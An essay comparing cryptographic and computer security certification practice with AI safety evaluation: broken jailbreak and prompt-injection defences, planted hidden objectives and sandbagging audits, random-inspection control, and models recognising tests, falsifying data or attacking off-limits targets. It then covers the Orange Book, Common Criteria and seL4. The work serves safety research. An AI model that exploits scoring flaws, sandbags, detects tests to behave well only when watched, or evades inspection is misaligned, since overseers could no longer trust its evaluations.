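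Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2025 that what a model reads in training can affect how it behaves. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use to train AI. One supposed flaw was that the systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws, and it went on to exploit the other five as well, though it had only read about those. The researchers deliberately trained for this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise by accident, but it does suggest that a method that relies on the model's ignorance is at risk.

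A direct test would need two copies of a model with the same planted fault, such as a hidden goal. Researchers would train one copy on a complete account of the detection method, then apply the method to both. If the method detects the fault 90% of the time in the copy without this training but 40% of the time in the copy with it, most of the method's apparent strength depended on secrecy. A stricter version would also reward the copy trained on the account for evading detection. Even a method that passed might fail on a more capable model that could make better use of the account, so researchers would have to repeat the test with each generation.

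The method can still have a key, in Kerckhoffs's sense of a small secret that is easy to replace. In random inspection, the key is which actions will be checked. Suppose a model knows that people thoroughly check 5% of its actions, but cannot predict which. If it misbehaves 100 times, it escapes notice with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If it needs to misbehave only once, it escapes 95% of the time, so people would have to check every action that could do irreversible harm. Since 2023, Redwood Research has run experiments on controlling untrusted models in which a team playing the part of the model plans its sabotage with full knowledge of the safety procedure.

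A model's ignorance of how it is tested is a much worse secret to rely on than a cryptographic key. Developers can filter papers about their methods out of the training data, but some copies will slip through, and the model can find the papers with one web search. Once it has learned how a test works, developers can't simply replace the secret, as two correspondents can by agreeing on a new key.

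### Reasons to keep some secrets

Cryptographers can publish a cipher with almost no risk, since knowing how AES works doesn't help anyone commit a crime. Publishing a model's weights gives others its capabilities, and the developer cannot take them back. Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's published models in 2023 for less than $200. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold the alignment method, which others could test on their own models if it were published.

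The risk of theft justifies tight security, but developers should also include theft in the threat model. If a system is safe only as long as its weights aren't stolen, the developer should say so, because thieves would run it without the monitoring and filters. Shannon would advise assuming that they eventually succeed. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can rarely tell whether security or commercial interest is the real reason.

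The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, because models do better on questions that appeared in their training data. When researchers at Scale AI wrote a fresh version of a well-known school mathematics test in 2024, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on it. Exposure does more damage in an alignment test, since a model that recognises the scenario learns when to behave well. Like cryptographic keys, test scenarios need to stay secret to be useful, but they are much harder to replace.

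Developers can keep test questions secret and still let outsiders check them later. Before testing, a developer could publish a hash of the questions and the scoring rule. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the questions, but any later change to either would produce a different hash. Independent testers could use the questions in private, and the developer could release them once they were no longer useful for testing. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the test after seeing the results, and judge whether it had been hard enough.

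## Whether surviving attack can count as evidence for AI systems

AI developers often report that testers failed to break a model's safeguards, or that they looked for signs of bad motives and found few. Cryptographers accept failed attacks as evidence if the attackers were capable, tried hard, would have reported a success and all worked on the same design. Safeguards resemble ciphers in that both are meant to stop attackers, who in this case are people trying to misuse a model. The comparison is less obvious for alignment, because alignment concerns what the model does of its own accord, and researchers disagree about whether it involves an attacker at all.

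### Published defences that fell

In 2013 researchers showed that they could change a picture too slightly for a person to notice and still make an image-recognition program mislabel it. They called such inputs adversarial examples, and other researchers soon published defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting these images. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they tried, although most of the designers had already tested their defences against attacks tailored to them.

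Language models introduced two new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it is supposed to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model reads, such as an email, that diverts it from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. The retests let the attacker adapt to each defence and use a lot of computing power.

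| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker does not know about | MELON | 95% |
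| A check the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%. The attack on MELON already succeeded 76% of the time before the attacker learned how the check worked, so keeping the check secret gave little protection. On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while contestants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

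Across these four rounds of testing, attackers at least partly broke 42 of 44 defences. They chose their targets, so the share of all defences that can be broken may be lower, but a new defence is clearly more likely to be flawed than a new cipher. Suppose 95% of new defences have a serious flaw. If reviewers who would catch 90% of such flaws find nothing, the defence still has about a 66% chance of being flawed, compared with 5% for the cipher in the earlier example.

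One of the two defenses that survived in 2018 was a form of adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model while training it. Nasr and colleagues say no other kind of training against attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and that this kind has done so only for the types of attack included in the training.

### Safeguards on commercial models

Large developers combine several defences and spend far more on them than academics can. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests these defences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they had examined. But breaking the systems had come to take more work. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another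 released six months later.

Progress was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to develop, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights were 15 times easier to compromise. More capable models were barely more robust, and UK AISI attributes robustness mostly to the effort developers put into their defences.

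This pattern continued into 2026. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Its testers then needed six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI still found some in every round of testing before launch, according to the security vendor Penligent.

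OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement in resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI tested Astra, without its outer safeguards, on prompts written to jailbreak its predecessors. In the high-risk biology category, Astra refused 97.3% of these prompts, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not learned to refuse them by training against that attacker. OpenAI's automated searches also found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then fixed.

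OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind and that it aims to make them costly to find. Cryptographers make a similar claim about ciphers, but breaking a cipher takes far more effort. The strongest safeguard in UK AISI's 2025 comparison took an expert one working day to break, while no computer can carry out the best attack on AES-128. The effort needed to find a jailbreak seems to be rising for the topics that developers defend most heavily, but it is hard to say how fast, because the seven-hour figure is for biology, the six-hour figure is for cybersecurity, and OpenAI counts processor time. An expert's hours are also a poor measure when attacks are automated, and the total cost in money would be a better one.

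### Searching for planted flaws

Cryptographers cannot measure how likely a review is to catch an existing flaw, but AI researchers can come closer to measuring this by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it.

Anthropic tried this in 2025 with the model it had taught about 52 flaws in automatic scoring systems. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from those systems, including by exploiting their flaws. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Because there were so few teams, and weights and data were always provided together, the result does not show which of the two mattered more.

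Anthropic later planted a similar objective in Llama 3.3, a model with public weights. Simple methods that used only the model's answers failed again, but researchers found an internal signal, related to reinforcement learning, that became active when the model exploited the scoring flaws. They did not run a contest, so they don't know whether this signal would have led a team to the objective.

UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared five models, some trained to underperform and some as decoys, and another team tried ten ways to tell them apart. Reading the models' answers hardly helped. Probes, which are small programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity, worked at first, but the first team then gave the models odd habits that set off false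 alarms. The most dependable method was to train a model on a single correct solution from the test, which restored full performance every time. This also improved the models that weren't sandbagging, so it could remove sandbagging without showing which models had been doing it.

A larger experiment replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten final guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised this to just over 50%. Tools that examine a model's internal workings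 helped less on average, though in one group of models the best of them raised detection of hidden opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

Access to internals therefore mattered less than the 2025 contest might suggest. One likely reason is that the winning teams in 2025 could also search the training data, while the agent had no tool for this. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use good evidence from its tools.

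A detection rate of about 50% is informative, but planted flaws may differ from accidental ones. Even among planted flaws, the agent found those that researchers had introduced through invented documents much more easily than those introduced through example conversations.

### A new model every few months

AES has not changed since 2001, so 25 years of attacks are all evidence about the same cipher. OpenAI released Astra about four months after UK AISI published its results on GPT-5.5, with GPT-5.6 in between. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra.

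Repairs also change the system that was tested. In an earlier round of testing, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI improved its monitoring in response. This made the system safer, but the testers had not yet attacked the new version. Developers rerun old jailbreaks on each new model, which is worth doing but covers only a fixed list of known attacks, much like the tests that made those 12 defences look strong.

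### What counts as a break

For ciphers, any method faster than trying every key counts as an attack, but each AI tester sets its own standard. UK AISI looks for a jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. OpenAI asks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it damages the model's abilities. Four outside firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met these criteria.

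Results depend on who decides which requests a model should refuse. In OpenAI's own test of severe biological requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses. SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different questions and criteria, so neither figure is wrong, but either one alone would be misleading.

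It is even harder to decide what counts as a failure of alignment. UK AISI put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The first result could reflect poor alignment or badly written instructions. The attacks in the second case are harder to excuse, but they are rare, and nobody has set an acceptable rate.

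### Models that recognise the test

Current models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo found this in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the first setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour here were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra suspected a test so often and there had been so little time.

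In 2026 Anthropic reported a similar trend for Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. The problem was serious enough in an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that Anthropic withheld its full results on scenarios involving blackmail and murder. It did not trust those results to represent what the model would do in a real case (quoted in Willison, 2025).

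If models recognised tests at random, the half they didn't recognise would still be good evidence. But the most revealing tests tend to be the least believable, because they involve situations, such as a chance to commit murder, that a real office assistant rarely encounters. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by replaying real tasks from its own staff. Astra mentioned a test in only 9.6% of those cases, but ordinary tasks rarely give a model much incentive to misbehave.

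A model can also look worse than it is if it attacks a target because it has correctly worked out that the target is fake. UK AISI could not tell how far this explained Astra's behaviour. The true rates of suspicion may well be higher than all these rates, which include only suspicions that a model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor had.

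### Is alignment a security problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has long argued that alignment requires a "security mindset", which he distinguishes from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid programmer encrypts a file of passwords in case someone steals it. A programmer with a security mindset designs the system so that it never stores the passwords at all, and wants a short argument for its safety that rests on very few assumptions. Yudkowsky thinks AI needs such arguments because a powerful system considers far more plans than its designers can. If its goals are slightly wrong, some of those plans will exploit whatever the designers overlooked.

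Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objected in 2023 that this borrows habits from a field with a different problem. Ciphers must withstand the worst case because an intelligent attacker looks for it. Training a model involves no such attacker, and the resulting model does not normally search for flaws in its training method. A hostile model might, but developers are trying not to create one.

Pope's objection is stronger as advice about training than about testing. Developers can reasonably try to train a model that never looks for loopholes, but evaluators can't assume the training worked, because that is what the test is supposed to establish.

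Another reply doesn't depend on the model being hostile. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that an attacker can only break safety assumptions that are false, and that a sufficiently capable learner will run into those anyway. If developers wrongly assume that their training data contains only good behaviour, a weak model may never pick up the few bad examples they missed, but a stronger one may learn from them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) connects this to the record of broken defences. Many alignment methods use one model to score another. Training then rewards whatever gets a high score, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes, so the scorer is under attack even though nobody intends it.

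Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal and is now UK AISI's chief scientist, has named two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Oversight has to hold in the worst case, and partial solutions are dangerous because they create false confidence. In "Basinland", alignment is hard but tolerates some error. If a model starts out close enough to good behaviour, further training and help from other AI systems bring it the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can together be enough. Irving does not claim to know which is closer to the truth.

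A clean test record is stronger evidence of safety in Basinland than in Adversaria. In Basinland, good behaviour across many varied situations is decent evidence that the model will behave well in the next one. In Adversaria, it mostly shows that the model has not yet encountered a gap worth exploiting, or that it can detect when it is being tested.

Researchers could test this by deliberately disturbing a well-behaved model. They would reward it for cheating for a while, return to normal training, and see whether the cheating disappears or only becomes harder to detect. They would then repeat the experiment on larger models. If stronger models recovered from larger disturbances, that would favour Basinland. If they seemed to recover on familiar tests but kept cheating on tests built afterwards, that would favour Adversaria.

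The evidence from Astra is mixed. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack off-limits infrastructure by giving it a nearly impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55% of runs and Astra in none, although OpenAI had not built training exercises to match the test. This is the result one would hope for in Basinland. But in UK AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It had apparently learned to leave one kind of forbidden target alone without learning the general rule. Its attacks dropped sharply when the instructions were clearer, which looks more like poor judgement about limits than a determined search for gaps, unless Astra was behaving well because it suspected a test.

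## The record of computer security certification

Outside groups that test AI models choose their own questions and definitions of failure, which makes their results hard to compare. The US government had a similar problem when it bought computers in the 1970s, because it had no common standard for judging manufacturers' security claims. It responded by certifying products against written criteria and giving each one a grade. The grade, now called an assurance level, measures how thoroughly a product was developed and examined, not how secure it is.

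### The Orange Book

By the late 1960s, US military agencies wanted many people to share one computer, including people without clearance for everything stored on it. In 1970 a panel under Willis Ware advised the Defense Department that no existing technology could make this safe. The department first paid contractors to build secure systems, then decided to publish criteria that ordinary manufacturers could try to meet. The criteria appeared in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A revised version became a formal military standard in December 1985.

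Each class kept the demands of the class below and added more.

| Class | Main additional demand |
|---|---|
| D | None; this class is for products that meet no higher one |
| C1 | Users can control who reads and changes their files |
| C2 | Individual logins, a log of users' actions, and no leftovers of deleted data in new files |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, which the system enforces whatever users want |
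| B2 | A formal model of the security rules |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model |
| A1 | A mathematical proof that the design follows the model, and secure delivery to customers |

Even at A1, the proof covered only the written design, not the program. Decades later, the proof of the seL4 operating system kernel also covered the code.

Evaluators from the NSA and government-funded research centres examined the products. Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, recalls the process from the manufacturers' side in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators had only the text. They argued with manufacturers about what counted as a "named object", and in one online exchange an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the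 evaluation community feels may be relevant". An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF as a likely C2 product, but RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because a new file could still contain data from a deleted one.

Evaluators also insisted on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required little of this documentation at those levels. Manufacturers hired people to write these documents, which, according to Lipner, satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

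### Few products at the top

The NSA's centre completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting new versions of the same product separately. Sixty were at C2 or B1 and only four at A1. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, reached A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation.

In 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began planning an A1 kernel for its VAX computers. A kernel is the core of an operating system. DEC had a working prototype by 1984 but did not start full trials outside the company until late 1989. By then the VAX model it ran on was slow and expensive for its time, and customers were replacing shared machines with workstations. DEC had also left out support for Ethernet networks to save time, and export rules would have hindered sales even to close US allies. Lipner, who managed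 the group building the kernel, cancelled it in 1990, before DEC had sold any copies, because he expected too few buyers.

Years of development and evaluation commonly made secure products expensive and out of date, so government buyers often waived their own requirements and bought ordinary ones. Low sales then made the next secure product even harder to justify.

The government turned to a more modest goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Manufacturers went along with it, but a C2 rating could cover less than buyers assumed. A panellist at a 2004 National Academies workshop said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't". Windows NT 3.5, for example, joined the list of evaluated products in June 1995. According to Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview*, the rating applied to the base operating system. Networking belonged to a later phase of the evaluation, which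 was still under way for the next major version, Windows NT 4.0. A support article, *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, explains that Microsoft left out certain components "to save time". Version 4.0 did not receive a C2 rating that included networked use until December 1999, about eleven weeks before Windows 2000 replaced it.

### The Common Criteria

European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria, so manufacturers had to have the same product evaluated twice. In the late 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both sets. It also treated what a product does and how closely evaluators have examined it as separate questions. The Orange Book had joined them, so a manufacturer could not get the closest scrutiny for a simple device without building in the military's secrecy labels.

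Three documents or grades define a Common Criteria certificate:

- The **security target** is the manufacturer's own statement of what evaluators will examine, which threats it must resist and what it assumes about its surroundings.
- A **protection profile** is a reusable set of requirements for one kind of product, such as smart cards or firewalls. Many security targets follow one.
- The **evaluation assurance level** (EAL) runs from 1 to 7. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the functions work as described. EAL4 adds a review of the design and a sample of the source code, and EAL7 requires formal proofs about the design.

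The manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate the product. A government body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate, which other member countries accept. Lipner counted 17 countries that ran evaluations and nine more that accepted the results. Members at first recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. Since 2014 they have recognised them only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile that the members wrote together. A group of European countries recognises higher levels among themselves, especially for smart cards.

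### Windows 2000 at EAL4

In October 2002 Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate, with an additional requirement for handling flaws. Microsoft (2002) described the effort as a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". But Jonathan Shapiro, an operating systems researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that there was now "a rigorous government certification" that Windows security was inadequate.

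Shapiro objected mainly to the threat model. Microsoft had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, whose requirements came from the old C2 class. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. It expressly excluded determined and well-funded attackers. Shapiro said this amounted to advising users not to connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone they did not trust completely.

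The official account, *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) from the US scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, assumes slightly less trust in insiders, because it allows that users might try to get around the controls. But it also assumes that administrators are honest and competent, that strangers cannot reach the machines, and that one management runs the whole network under the same rules. The last condition excludes the internet, so Shapiro was right about the most important omission.

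The laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five kinds of installation and added tests of its own, so Shapiro went too far when he also compared EAL4 to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but none of the numbers. In the mailing-list post *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) conceded that the step up from EAL3 was meaningful, since "to achieve EAL4 you actually need to have a design". Still, EAL4 required the evaluators to rule out only weaknesses that an attacker of low ability could exploit.

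In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in a Windows service that accepts requests from other computers. It infected hundreds of thousands of machines running Windows 2000 or Windows XP. Nothing in the Windows certificate was false, because the attack came from outside the environment it described. But few people who read that Windows was certified would have known about this limit.

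Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in July. But the certificate covered Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one named patch, so anyone who installed the fix was no longer running the version the laboratory had examined. The certificate remained valid until September 2012, according to records compiled by sec-certs, a project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Microsoft had stopped issuing security updates for Windows 2000 more than two years earlier.

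### Two flaws in certified chips

Evaluators examine smart-card chips much more closely than operating systems, and physically attack the chips in the laboratory. Two serious flaws in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon still got through certification.

Researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues announced the first, ROCA, in 2017. It affected the way the chips generated RSA keys, which depend on two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes *p* of the form

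*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes, *k* and *a* are random, and mod means taking the remainder after division. For a 2048-bit key, each prime has 1,024 bits but *M* has about 971, so only about 53 bits are left for *k*. The term with *a* adds some variety, but much less than a free choice of primes would. An attacker who saw only the public key could recover the secret primes with about 140 years of work for one processor core, which many rented cores could do in days for tens of thousands of dollars.

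Estonia had put the chips in about 750,000 identity cards, which citizens use to sign documents and vote online. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) traces how the warning reached the government. In June 2017 an Austrian body sent a memo to all EU members. It listed two affected products and named the company that had assembled them, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so Estonian officials could not tell that the memo concerned them. They learned of the problem in early September, shortly before elections with online voting.

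The second flaw, EUCLEAK, became public in September 2024. Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab found that the time Infineon's software took for one step of a signature varied slightly with secret numbers. Roche could recover the signing key from a YubiKey, a device for logging in to accounts, by recording its chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker would need the device in hand for some minutes, the skill to open it, and roughly $11,000 of equipment. Owners could not repair older YubiKeys because the software on them cannot be updated.

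By Roche's count, the flaw had survived 14 years and about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. These evaluations were not independent, because evaluators attacked much the same software with similar methods, and card makers could build on the chip's existing certificate. This reuse saves money but spreads a single oversight across many certificates. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

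### What the statistics show

Janovsky and colleagues studied thousands of certificates, because two famous failures cannot show whether certification generally works. They matched the records of 5,356 certificates, current and expired, by computer to the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities. They found at least one recorded vulnerability for 362 certificates, or about 7%. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public only after the product was certified. The most common kinds, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, were much the same as in open-source software.

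They then used a rank correlation to test whether products at higher levels did better. A rank correlation runs from −1, if the higher-graded product always has the lower figure, to +1, if it always has the higher figure, with 0 for no consistent relationship.

| Grade | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
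| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Control over versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |

A product's overall level had no detectable relationship with its number of vulnerabilities, but products at higher levels tended to have less severe ones. The correlation with severity was −0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank, though Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship strong.

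Certification may not have caused even that result. Manufacturers seek different levels for different kinds of product, and a simple device may have milder flaws than an operating system whatever level each holds. The severity averages also leave out products with no recorded vulnerabilities. The study does not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so it cannot show how many flaws certification prevented.

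The number of recorded vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look. If a popular product has 10 flaws and researchers find half of them, the database shows five. If an obscure one has 40 and researchers find 5%, it shows two, and the product with four times as many flaws looks more secure. Such differences in scrutiny could hide a real benefit of higher certification levels or make one appear where none exists.

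The biggest gap in the data is smart cards. Janovsky and colleagues left them out of the comparison because the database listed only two distinct flaws for the whole category, including ROCA. They attribute the low count to the industry, which does not usually report its flaws there. The data therefore contain almost no information about the products that undergo the most demanding evaluations.

A manual check of 100 certificates found that 89% of the matches were right, but the database misses many vulnerabilities. The study also counts flaws anywhere in a product, even in parts that the evaluators never examined. A manufacturer could fairly object to that, though most buyers want the whole product to be secure.

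### Why certified products fail

The person who relies on a certificate is usually not the one who paid for it. Ware's panel wanted experts to test a computer on behalf of whoever was responsible for running it, and the NSA's evaluations roughly followed that plan. Now the manufacturer picks the laboratory. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson argue in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that this rewards laboratories for asking fewer questions. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case where a government had done so. Strict laboratories complained to them of losing business. AI developers who choose and pay their own auditors create the same conflict of interest.

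The manufacturer also decides what to submit. IBM's 4758, a tamper-resistant device in which banks kept their keys, held the highest grade under FIPS 140, a separate US standard for encryption equipment. Evaluators had examined its protective mesh, sensors and core software, but not the program that controlled which keys a user could export. That program would export a long key only if it was encrypted under another long key. A long key was two halves, each the size of an old DES key. In 2001 Mike Bond showed that an attacker could, without touching the certified mesh, have the device create two short keys, find both by trying every possibility, and join them into a long key with a known value. The device would then export the bank's keys encrypted under that long key, so the attacker could decrypt them.

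Manufacturers can also exclude a danger from evaluation by assuming it will not occur. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. Evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera against attacks from that network, an obvious danger for such a device.

Some products are advertised as certified when no certificate exists. Murdoch and colleagues studied the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal from which a criminal could collect PINs using a small hole and a bent paperclip. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under the Common Criteria, but no government body had reviewed the evaluation or issued a certificate. The UK banking association that ran this arrangement called such terminals "evaluated", and some manufacturers advertised theirs as certified. The researchers could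 not find out which laboratory had evaluated the i3300, and their request for the report was refused.

Evaluators can end up reviewing paperwork instead of attacking the product, as Shapiro complained. Laboratories can check documents on a predictable schedule and budget, whereas nobody knows how long it will take to find an unknown flaw. From the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner says it became evident that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. The governments behind the Common Criteria eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents had brought no benefit.

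Finally, software changes faster than laboratories can examine it. The Common Criteria let a manufacturer make minor changes without a full new evaluation if it files an analysis of their effects. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates for products with known vulnerabilities. One update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. In several, the flaws were declared outside the scope of the certificate, for reasons given in documents that are not public.

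Under this rule, customers must choose between keeping the exact version that evaluators examined and installing the fixes that protect them. Most should install the fixes. Airlines face a milder version of this problem because their regulators have procedures for approving repairs and can make them compulsory.

### The case for narrower certificates

Lipner credits certification with raising the minimum. Most large manufacturers sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required, such as individual access rights and logs, are now standard, though they might have become standard anyway. Lipner thinks the harm outweighed the good, because the criteria diverted researchers and manufacturers into documents and controls that customers never used.

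Certification also forces manufacturers to work in an orderly way. They have to write down what their product protects, track versions and explain how the parts fit together. The correlations are consistent with a benefit, as the grade for version control was among those most closely associated with milder flaws. But a company can follow an orderly process and still make a mathematical mistake, as Infineon did with ROCA.

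The case for certification is strongest for narrow products. A smart card has a small program, few functions and an obvious threat model, in which the attacker has both the card and a laboratory. European evaluators share a catalogue of known attacks and try them on real chips, by measuring power use or disturbing the circuits with lasers. This testing missed the ROCA and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities, but each took specialist researchers to find, and exploiting EUCLEAK still requires physical access. Flaws in Windows 2000 took far less expert attention to find. There is too little public data to tell how much of the difference comes from certification and how much from the simplicity of the product.

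The US scheme has moved in this direction. In 2014 it stated that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost. It now evaluates products only against approved protection profiles, with specified tests for each function, and no longer awards EAL grades. Results are easier to compare and repeat, and a manufacturer has less freedom to leave a threat out of the evaluation. But a fixed list of tests covers only the flaws its writers anticipated, so a product can pass every test and still contain others.

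The European Union has kept more of the old approach. Its scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and is replacing the national schemes. It uses the Common Criteria but has two main levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators must consider. Certificates normally last no more than five years. The manufacturer must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their impact, and a certificate can be suspended or withdrawn if the product no longer meets the requirements. Manufacturers can also have their patching procedure evaluated in advance, so that they can more easily fix a product without losing its certificate. These rules handle patches much better than the older schemes did, but the manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory.

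## Machine-checked proofs of software and of AI systems

A certification laboratory can run only so many tests and read only so much code. Formal verification can cover every possible input at once, by proving that a program does what a written description requires. Unlike the design proofs of Orange Book class A1, a proof about the program itself has three parts:

- The specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do.
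- A model of the program and the machine, with exact rules for how each instruction changes the computer's memory.
- A proof that the program, running on the modelled machine, always meets the specification. A small piece of software called a proof checker confirms every logical step.

The checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but it does not check whether the specification and the model are right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof that it does would be valid. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

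### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls all of a computer's memory and devices, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel's code follows its specification.

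The proof covers the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make, the executable specification adds data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the kernel itself. The theorem is that the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids. For each pair of neighbouring levels, the proof shows that if the two start in matching states, then for every step the more detailed level can take, the other has a step that leaves them matching again. Combining the results for the two pairs gives the theorem.

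It follows that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and that no program can subvert it with a malformed request. The proof places no conditions on the programs that run on it, which may be "benign, buggy, or malicious".

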